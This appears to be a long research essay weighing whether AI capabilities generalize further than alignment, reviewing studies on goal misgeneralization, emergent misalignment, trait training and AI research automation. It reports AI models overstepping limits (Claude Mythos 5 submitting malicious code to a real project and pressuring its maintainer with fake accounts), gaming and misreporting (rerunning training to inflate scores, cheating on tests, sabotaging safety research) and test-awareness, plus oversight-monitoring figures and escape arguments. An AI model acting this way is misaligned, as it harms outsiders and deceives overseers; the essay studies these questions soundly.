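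Training could also damage a skill. Tsiokos started with a network that computed the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and updated it once, to improve only its predictions. In three runs, the updated network computed 393, 5 and 518 of the totals correctly. An update a tenth of the size did far less harm. Some of the networks' other failures remain unexplained, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

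### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which models' scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Similarly, a rich country might win more Olympic medals than a poor one in both rowing and judo, although training its rowers does nothing for its judo team. Medal counts would then show a strong general factor even though no general athletic ability caused it.

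An AI model could have a single general ability and still perform unevenly because it can't apply that ability equally well everywhere. Patchy knowledge can cause this, as Gans's model shows, and so can poor access to information or tools. METR cites a finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on one test of computer use, and a model that clicks in the wrong place may still have identified the right action. Claude Fable 5 did much better on the picture test when it could run its own image-processing code, so poor access to information or tools probably caused some of its failures there too.

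Tsiokos's networks look more like the contingent world, because they developed little beyond what the game required. But a person adding up one column of a bill also ignores the other columns, and could add them if asked. The experiment measured what the networks already had available, not how quickly they could have learned to add up another slot.

Uneven skills that result from developers' choice of training data are compatible with either world. A student who takes ten maths courses and no drawing classes will be better at maths whether or not the same intelligence serves for both. The two worlds differ in whether the maths courses also improve the student's drawing. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced maths. It considers developers' heavy spending on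 specialized training data stronger evidence, but notes that the skills learned from that data might still carry over widely.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained them to do, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Scores would follow it in the deep world but not in the contingent world. Such a test is hard for outsiders to design, because they haven't seen a model's training data and so don't know what is unusual for it. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training one copy of a model on a single field, then comparing it in many other fields with a copy that didn't get that training.

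The answer matters more to Soares's argument than jaggedness does. In the contingent world, abilities could keep improving across the board as long as developers paid for each improvement, but there would be no common core to learn, and so no reason to expect a sudden leap into fields the model had not been trained in. In the deep world, jaggedness would not prevent such a leap. If the newest model in the invented table improved by two more standard deviations at everything, it would be four above the average person at proofs and one above at counting regions. Without the limit on z-scores, its J would still be 1.31, even though it would now beat the average person at all three tasks.

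## Whether alignment transfers worse than capability in the same models

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of agents that kept their skills in a new setting but didn't pursue the goal their developers intended. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

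Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and define it by two conditions. In the new environment, the agent has to earn little reward, and on average its behaviour has to satisfy

P(τ | pursuing some goal) > P(τ | pursuing no goal)

where τ is everything the agent does from start to finish. An agent that keeps running into monsters also earns little reward, but its behaviour doesn't look like the pursuit of anything, so that is only a failure of capability.

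A raw score can hide the difference, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training levels gave the agents no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand wall, since reaching either meant reaching both. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the developers wanted lines, the agent learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

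More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could cope with coins anywhere. Variation helped less in mazes, where agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training. This remedy also requires developers to know which two goals they need to separate.

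The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can keep its skill in a new setting without pursuing the intended goal. It is weaker evidence about which usually generalizes further, because moving the coin leaves the required jumping and dodging unchanged. If the researchers had changed the game's gravity instead, the agents might have lost their skill, and then nobody could have told what goal they were pursuing. A fair comparison needs a change that could disrupt both the skill and the pursuit of the intended goal.

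### One shift in input, two measurements

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, came close to making that comparison. They gave eight language models some practice with a rule-based way of rewriting text that kept its meaning, and tested them on both ordinary and rewritten text. They measured skill on 100 questions each from tests of general knowledge, science and school maths, and also measured how often each model gave a harmful response to 100 harmful requests.

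Before this adaptation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on the rewritten versions of all three tests. It also gave no harmful responses, but there is little reason to credit this to good values, since a model has to understand a request to do harm by answering it.

The adapted model's results, in percent, were:

| | Ordinary text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 62.7 | 53.0 |
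| Science | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| School maths | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Harmful responses | 13.3 | 74.3 |

To compare the two traits, one can work out what share of each survived the change:

share retained = score on rewritten text ÷ score on ordinary text

The model's average skill score was 78.2% on ordinary text and 77.0% on rewritten text, so it retained 98% of its skill. It responded safely to 86.7% of harmful requests in ordinary text and 25.7% in rewritten text, so it retained 30% of its safe behaviour. Adaptation had already made the model somewhat worse at both on ordinary text, so its results on rewritten text were 90% of the original model's skill and 26% of its safe behaviour on ordinary text.

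The same calculation for the four smaller models with downloadable weights gives a less uniform picture:

| Model | Skill retained | Safe responses retained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 112% | 34% |
| Gemma-7B | 87% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 112% |

Llama's figure exceeds 100% because it did better on rewritten text than on ordinary text, where adaptation had lowered its performance. Qwen's average obscures a fall in maths from 75.0% to 4.7%. It kept only 6% of its maths performance but 34% of its safe behaviour, so alignment transferred better than capability on that one comparison. Mistral already gave harmful responses to four in five requests on ordinary text, so it had little safe behaviour to lose.

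Two newer commercial models, which Li and colleagues adapted without changing their weights, did better. The rate of harmful responses from Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, so it retained 58% of its safe behaviour, while its skill scores changed by 7.3, 0.0 and 2.0 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12%, so it retained 88%. Claude's scores stayed high in science and maths but dropped further in general knowledge, apparently because it became more reserved on multiple-choice questions. It is hard to conclude from this evidence that Claude's alignment generalized less far than its skill.

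### How much the comparison can bear

Capability and alignment have no common scale, and Li and colleagues don't treat them as comparable in size. They can be compared by the share of each that a model retains or by how much more often it fails. By the second measure, GPT-4.1 mini's wrong answers became about 6% more common and its harmful responses 5.6 times as common. Claude's harmful responses rose from zero, which makes the ratio infinite, although it still responded safely 88% of the time. The gap between the two traits is wide by either measure for GPT-4.1 mini, but for Claude it depends on which measure is used.

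The measures do have one advantage: both are averages over fixed sets of questions, which avoids judging skill by a model's best attempt and alignment by its worst.

A more serious problem is that the adaptation data in the main experiments included some harmful examples, which could have taught the models to misbehave. Li and colleagues checked this by testing Llama3-8B with no harmful examples in the adaptation data. Its rate of harmful responses was 1.7% on ordinary text and 40.3% on rewritten text. It retained 61% of its safe behaviour and practically all of its skill. Harmful examples therefore explain a good part of the gap in the main results, but not all of it.

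Even the cleaner run favoured capability, because the model practised mostly useful tasks on the new kind of text, without the same practice in declining harmful requests. GPT-4.1 mini's initial scores of zero show that its skill didn't carry over by itself either. The experiment shows that restoring a model's skill on an unfamiliar kind of text doesn't automatically restore its good behaviour. This finding is narrower than the asymmetry thesis, but the worry is realistic, because a developer who extends a model to a new kind of work may well train it only on that work and assume that good behaviour will follow.

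Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of alignment, so Li and colleagues also tested sycophancy and social bias. On rewritten text, GPT-4.1 mini sided with the user's mistaken or unsupported view 70.3% of the time, up from 56.0%, and chose a stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question 28.7% of the time, up from 7.3%. Gemini 3 Flash also got worse on both. By the measure used above, GPT-4.1 mini retained 68% of its resistance to sycophancy and 77% of its unbiased behaviour. These losses are much smaller than the loss of safe responses, and some could be failures of reading comprehension, since noticing that a question is ambiguous takes some skill.

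When the researchers corrupted the rewritten text so heavily that the models could barely use it, skill and harmful responses usually disappeared together, as one would expect if the models were harmless at the start only because they lacked the ability to be harmful. But with one kind of corruption, Llama still gave harmful responses 36% of the time even though test scores fell to almost zero. Giving a harmful response apparently takes less understanding than passing these tests, which is another reason not to compare the two sets of percentages directly.

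### Dispositions that spread

Experiments since 2025 have found that training a model's conduct in one field can change its conduct in others, which is evidence against the view that alignment is always a thin layer that applies only to familiar-looking text. The first of these experiments dealt with bad conduct. As Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Betley and colleagues and later researchers found that models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, also began to give harmful advice and deceive people in unrelated settings. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

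Jagadeesh's group at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's scores fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on two health tests, and by similar amounts (0.36, 0.46 and 0.27) on three alignment tests not specific to health.

A popular explanation is that a language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training selects one of them. Someone who keeps giving dangerous medical advice is probably unkind or dishonest rather than just confused about medicine, so training a model on such advice could make it more likely to adopt that whole character. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite supporting work by Wang and colleagues, who found that pushing a model's internal state toward patterns associated with toxic characters reliably increased misbehaviour across many tasks. Dupré la Tour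 found that bad-advice training suppressed patterns associated with being a helpful assistant, and that restoring them could make the model behave well again.

The spread of bad dispositions is worrying because a small mistake in one part of training could produce a model that behaves badly everywhere. Reinforcement learning makes such mistakes likely. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models began trying to sabotage safety research at about the same point in training as they learned to cheat on their tasks. This fits Bushnaq's argument that imperfect scoring harms values more than skills.

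But the spread of harmful behaviour is evidence against the view that training can only change a model's behaviour superficially. It could be that the good behaviour was itself superficial and harmful training only removed it. Answering that objection would require evidence that good behaviour spreads too.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

To test this directly, Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in which a good response would show those traits. In one training run, these conversations, scored for the traits, made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A baseline model got the same amount of training on the ordinary data alone.

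The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests, which were mostly built by other people for other purposes. Its scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and three scores got significantly worse.

The most telling run used only conversations about health, and the resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests. On impossible programming problems, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its alignment score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The model still cheated often, but the training conversations contained nothing about programming, so the disposition generalized far beyond the training domain. On the researchers' version of Betley's misalignment test, the gain was only 3.7 points and could have been chance.

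The trait-trained model's good conduct was also harder to undo. When a prompt told the baseline model to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, so it retained 36%. The trait-trained model fell from 0.455 to about 0.336 and retained 74%. After harmful fine-tuning, its score on the misalignment test dropped by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. However, the comparison model hadn't been through reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits.

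Three other explanations don't fully explain the main result. Training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so exposure to moral subject matter wasn't enough. The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of responses versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chats. But on questions that neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It might also have become better at recognizing tests. It still beat the baseline on 14 of 16 tests drawn from real users' conversations, which should look less artificial, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

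The training did not lower the model's skills. Its score rose by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 on a software engineering test. It is therefore hard to say from this experiment whether alignment or capability generalizes further. The experiment does show that a modest amount of alignment training can change behaviour well outside the subject it covers, which is evidence against the claim that alignment never generalizes.

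Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for something like a general factor in alignment. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of 0.107, and the first component accounted for 28.2% of the variance. Both figures are higher than chance would produce but far below Epoch AI's figures for capabilities. The sets of models and tests differ, and noisy tests correlate weakly whatever they measure. Still, models' good qualities seem to be only weakly correlated. This slightly supports Soares's view that there is no basin of attraction for good goals, though the fact that they correlate at all counts slightly against it.

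### Stories about good behaviour

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a related experiment that failed. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, such as news features and film plots, describing AI systems that chose the right action. A second copy got documents in which the AI chose the wrong action, and a third got neither set. All three then went through the same training in maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

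On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary chat tests, the difference mostly disappeared. Both trained copies did at least as well as the untrained one, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the copy trained on good ones. On tests of agents, the three copies were indistinguishable on average.

OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment in any form may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behavior later. OpenAI also cautions that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that other kinds of document might work better. An earlier study by Tice and colleagues, which supplied the documents, found larger effects on the nearby questions.

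The contrast with the health experiment suggests that it matters whether training rewards a model for acting well or only shows it accounts of others acting well. The comparison can't establish this, because the models and tests also differed. The failed experiment also shows that bad dispositions don't always spread, since training on stories about treacherous AI did not produce a noticeably treacherous agent.

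How deeply alignment training changes a model may depend on the method, even when the data are the same. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) used 251,334 human moral judgements to train four models in two ways. A standard method taught each model to prefer the right verdict, and the models soon gave it 69–78% of the time. But their internal representations of moral concepts hardly changed, and they became easier to trick. Attacks in a standard test succeeded 37.6% of the time against one eight-billion-parameter model, up from 26.2% before the training.

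The other method adjusted the models' internal states without using their answers, so that actions people judge alike, such as a slap and a severe beating, would also be alike inside the model. This improved the verdicts only slightly but cut the success rate of the same attacks to 14.7%. General ability stayed roughly the same under both methods, though the three models from one family became slightly worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

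The standard method thus produced a model that was better at identifying what is wrong but worse at refusing to help with it. This is a problem for Millidge's hope that a good grasp of human values will lead to good behaviour.

### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

An accident in July 2026 let researchers study that step in a stronger model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and was running without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project that had no part in the exercise, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026),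 no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it sincerely believed this, the failure might have come from a mistaken belief rather than bad values. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these explanations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

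On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

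After about four additions of information, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But after sixteen, it still went ahead with the attack in every observed run.

Adding an explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, although the model still disregarded it in three of 25 runs. The model seems to have given weight to the prohibition but very little to the prospect of hurting someone.

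A milder interpretation is that the model had learned the facts but didn't use them during the task. As with the reversal curse, it may have needed a question that called for them directly. Some evidence fits this, since only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm, and the subject may not have come up in many of the others. If this interpretation is right, the failure would be partly one of capability.

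It doesn't explain the runs in which a model did consider harm and carried on, or why the mistakes favored one conclusion. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model were only careless, it would sometimes err the other way. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task. Anthropic also identified biased reasoning in several incidents, along with recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

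Six of the seven models that the researchers tested this way often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three of them, all from Anthropic.

This seems to fit the asymmetry thesis, since Mythos 5's technical skill held up through a long and unusual task, but its stated concern for other people did not guide its actions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because developers give models a great deal of practice at long technical tasks. The task may have resembled the training behind the model's skill more than the training behind its restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues raise the possibility that Anthropic's alignment training carried over less well to long,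 difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about training needed to test it.

They also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually said its results were fabricated. GPT-5.5 never got that far, but when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. Like GPT-4.1 mini before adaptation, it was harmless partly because it wasn't capable of doing harm. The researchers think this limited capability might partly explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to its successors, and from Claude Opus 4.8, at 8%, to Mythos 5.

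Anthropic's later models did not follow that pattern. Opus 5 attempted delivery in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none, and they mostly gave the right reasons for stopping. They may be better aligned, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion.

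## Whether the threshold has been crossed, and whether the condition can be tested

In those simulated runs, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked an outsider, while the later Opus 5.5 never did. A defender of the asymmetry thesis could discount Opus 5.5's good record, because Soares and Yudkowsky made their claim only about systems whose capabilities have begun to generalize far. The strength of that reply depends on whether the systems of late 2026 have crossed that threshold and whether anyone could tell.

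Models passed the lowest candidate threshold, generalizing "at all", years ago. Of the higher thresholds, Soares's requires a system to master new fields well enough to be dangerous, Byrnes's requires it to keep learning without people, and Bushnaq's requires it to notice and repair its own faulty skills. AI research is a good place to look for all three abilities, because a researcher has to come up with ideas, drop the bad ones and build on the rest.

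### Two tests of AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent one invented by humans. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) and asked them to find a new way to improve a model after pretraining, without internet access. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

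On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for training time and counting only what the task allowed, the figure was 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye can't say how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. A model that can tell a real improvement from a lucky one has some of the judgment that Byrnes's threshold requires, but these models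 didn't use it to find a better method.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original SDPO, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem.

The test is harsh, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas that researchers try never become papers. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not match SDPO either, and most people couldn't invent it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models have whatever people have and chimpanzees lack, which is one of Soares's descriptions of the threshold.

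*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents a task with no score to beat: answering the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One question was about the characters a language model can take on and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables relies on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

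The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their judgment was much worse. They started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, rejected them after small, weak tests, and settled for unconvincing negative findings. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

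The agents had a separate copy of the model review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The experiments needed redesigning, but the agents only added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could train models on those judgments. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

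This is mixed evidence on Bushnaq's threshold. When a new experiment seemed to overturn one agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But it couldn't repair a badly designed study, even with a description of what was wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents repeatedly dropped attractive claims and reported honest negative results instead. Owen and Bye had asked for a higher score, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a conference paper, which can report that something doesn't work. That may explain why the results differed. If so, how honest a model is about its research depends partly on whether an honest report would count as failing.

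Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own answers to the questions, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Labs have since released stronger models, and nobody knows yet how they would do.

### What has dated in Byrnes's account

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not have all three of generation, selection and open-ended accumulation "to any significant degree". But he allowed that models might have all three within a year, and that OpenAI's unreleased models might already be developing them.

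Generation is no longer in much doubt, since the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues came up with roughly the same ideas as the human researchers. Selection depends on the field. Byrnes expected AI to learn mathematics without limit if a proof checker judged its work, and the proofs of 2026 support that prediction. He cared more about fields without a checker, where the evidence for selection is weak. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models that METR asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that its staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and moral philosophy was one of Byrnes's examples of a subject with no outside judge.

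Byrnes borrows another writer's distinction between people who are good at mathematics because they spot patterns fast and those who are good at it because they have a feel for which ideas are sound. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck felt like "a dumb ox" beside quicker colleagues, but he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of the subject. The agents that abandoned good hypotheses after a few hours look more like the quick colleagues, without the feel for which ideas were worth pursuing.

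Byrnes's description is most out of date on accumulation. He thought that a model's corrections lasted only as long as its current text. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. This is still far from what Byrnes's mathematicians do in their locked building. A game provides feedback on how its players did, and ten plays are too few to show whether the improvement would continue.

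### Who does the research at Anthropic

The companies' own figures differ because they cover work that people and models do together. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it is publishing such figures so that outsiders can see how much of AI research AI now does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the task from a general instruction while a person only supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the measured work.

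The 26% figure is rough. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into types. One copy of Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and another rated how much of the work AI did. Claude may overstate AI's share. The figure also doesn't show whether people kept the most important decisions, such as which experiment to run next. If they did, a model could lead a quarter of the work and still fail as badly as Kirgis's agents when left alone.

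People watch most of this work less closely than the word "supervised" suggests. In August, one automatic system checked over a billion actions by Anthropic's agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 conversations a week for a further check, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Byrnes was reassured by current models partly because people still chose which of the models' ideas to keep. That is becoming less true for single actions, even if people still make the decisions about whole projects.

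One could also apply Byrnes's threshold to Anthropic as a whole. Claude helps build the next Claude, so what it gets right does accumulate, through the company's staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of how much this speeds up progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the increase from continuing. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

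Byrnes's threshold is about what happens without people, so a company full of people hasn't crossed it. But such a company might be how a model reaches the threshold.

As for Soares's threshold, a system that can't finish a research project alone probably can't master bioengineering alone. Models also fall short at ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best two scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the successors of those two, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Released models don't seem to have crossed either Soares's threshold or Byrnes's. They have crossed Bushnaq's in programming and some other fields where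 errors show up by themselves.

### A refinement or a rescue

A defender of the thesis may be right that today's models are below the threshold, but a critic could still suspect that the threshold exists to protect the thesis from evidence.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a fair refinement of a theory from an excuse. When a theory first fails, scientists usually change a surrounding assumption rather than drop the theory, and Lakatos thought this was often reasonable. He called a change progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. He called a theory degenerating if scientists keep making changes that only explain away its failures.

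In the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune very near the spot. Mercury was straying too, and Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it wasn't there. Both proposals could have seemed like excuses when he made them, but astronomers could check each one by looking where he said the planet should be.

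By this standard, the threshold clause does well at first. Soares and Yudkowsky included it in their claim in 2022, so it isn't really a change to the thesis, and they can't have invented it to explain the failures of models that didn't exist yet.

However, neither of them specified how to measure the threshold, so a defender can decide where it lies after seeing the results. If a model proves a famous conjecture and behaves well, the defender can say that it wasn't general enough to count, then say that generality has begun to arrive when the next model behaves badly. The 2022 wording allows both responses, so even if Soares wrote the clause honestly, defenders could still use it as an excuse.

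The nearest thing to a fixed marker of the threshold is Yudkowsky's description of the Riemann hypothesis as the canary for dangerously advanced AI. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis. A canary only warns that danger is near, so this doesn't commit Yudkowsky to saying that Claude has crossed the threshold. But anyone who accepts the marker should find it harder to dismiss the good behaviour of models built after the proof on the grounds that they are far below the threshold.

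Lakatos would also ask for a new prediction that came true. Soares predicted that models would improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and on many measures they have. But people who think alignment is fairly easy would predict the same thing. Soares differs from them in predicting that the improvement won't survive the leap in capabilities, and nobody can check that until there is a leap. In Lakatos's terms, the clause has so far been neither degenerating nor progressive.

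### What Soares would count against the claim

In a footnote to *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares imagines a reader asking whether he will keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence comes in that it is easy. He replies that he is naming in advance some results he wouldn't count as evidence against his view, partly so that he can point back to the post when people "crow later and request an update". His example is a language model that learns to answer moral questions as well as it answers any other kind.

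Saying in advance what doesn't count is better than announcing it afterwards, and he has a reason for these exclusions, since knowing what people value is a capability. But his list doesn't help someone who wants to know what would count.

He describes three things that could change his mind about the sharp left turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model of it. AI could pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he expects to recognize these thresholds only when he sees them. A full superintelligence developed without one would obviously convince him, but too late to matter.

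Of these, only the thresholds could come from testing AI systems in time to be useful, and he left them undefined. This makes the claim hard to falsify soon enough for a developer to use the result, but not unfalsifiable, which is Barnett and colleagues' complaint. It is reasonable to ask Soares whether the proofs of 2026 counted as such thresholds. If so, he should have become a little less confident, and if not, it would help if he said in advance what would count.

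Soares admits that his view has an "inconvenient property": people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because he thinks most of the evidence that could warn them, such as human evolution, is already available. His view could well be true, since some dangers do give little warning, but a false theory could have the same property. This is a reason to put more work into the other thing that would change his mind, a technical understanding of how AI systems form goals.

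### Whether danger needs generality

These questions matter less if an AI can be dangerous without being general. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, give arguments on both sides.

A very jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan without people to fill its gaps, and those people can stop it. A catastrophic act usually takes several skills together. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, programming and knowledge of the field. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest that a jagged system is less likely to escape human control than a smooth one, and that a rise in a model's weakest abilities may be a warning sign.

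The opposite case is what they call the Golem Problem, after the powerful but literal-minded servant of Jewish legend. A system might be superhuman at programming or science but lack the common sense to use those skills safely. It could pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences, or someone could use it to do great harm deliberately. Mythos 5 was a mild case, since it attacked skillfully but reasoned poorly about the maintainer.

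These arguments are about different dangers. Soares fears a system that defeats humanity on its own, and gaps in its capabilities offer some protection against that. But the protection lasts only while the people who fill the gaps would notice something was wrong and refuse to help. A criminal wouldn't refuse, and an engineer who supplies the judgment while Claude does the programming has no reason to, since this is how the job works now. Other models would probably fill the gaps less well than one might expect, because models tend to be weak at the same things.

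Morris and colleagues raise another possibility, which fits the evidence from 2026 closely. They cite earlier work finding that engineering is the main bottleneck in machine learning research. If so, a model that is excellent at engineering but poor at choosing research directions could still greatly speed up AI research. Opus 4.8 had roughly that profile in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and METR found a doubling of speed at Anthropic. A model with such narrow strengths could therefore lead to the general system that Soares has in mind, even if it never became general itself. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its weaknesses by teaching itself.

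They also think a peak in one ability isn't enough without some minimum level of others. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but had almost no memory or ability to plan would probably change little. Nobody knows how high that minimum is.

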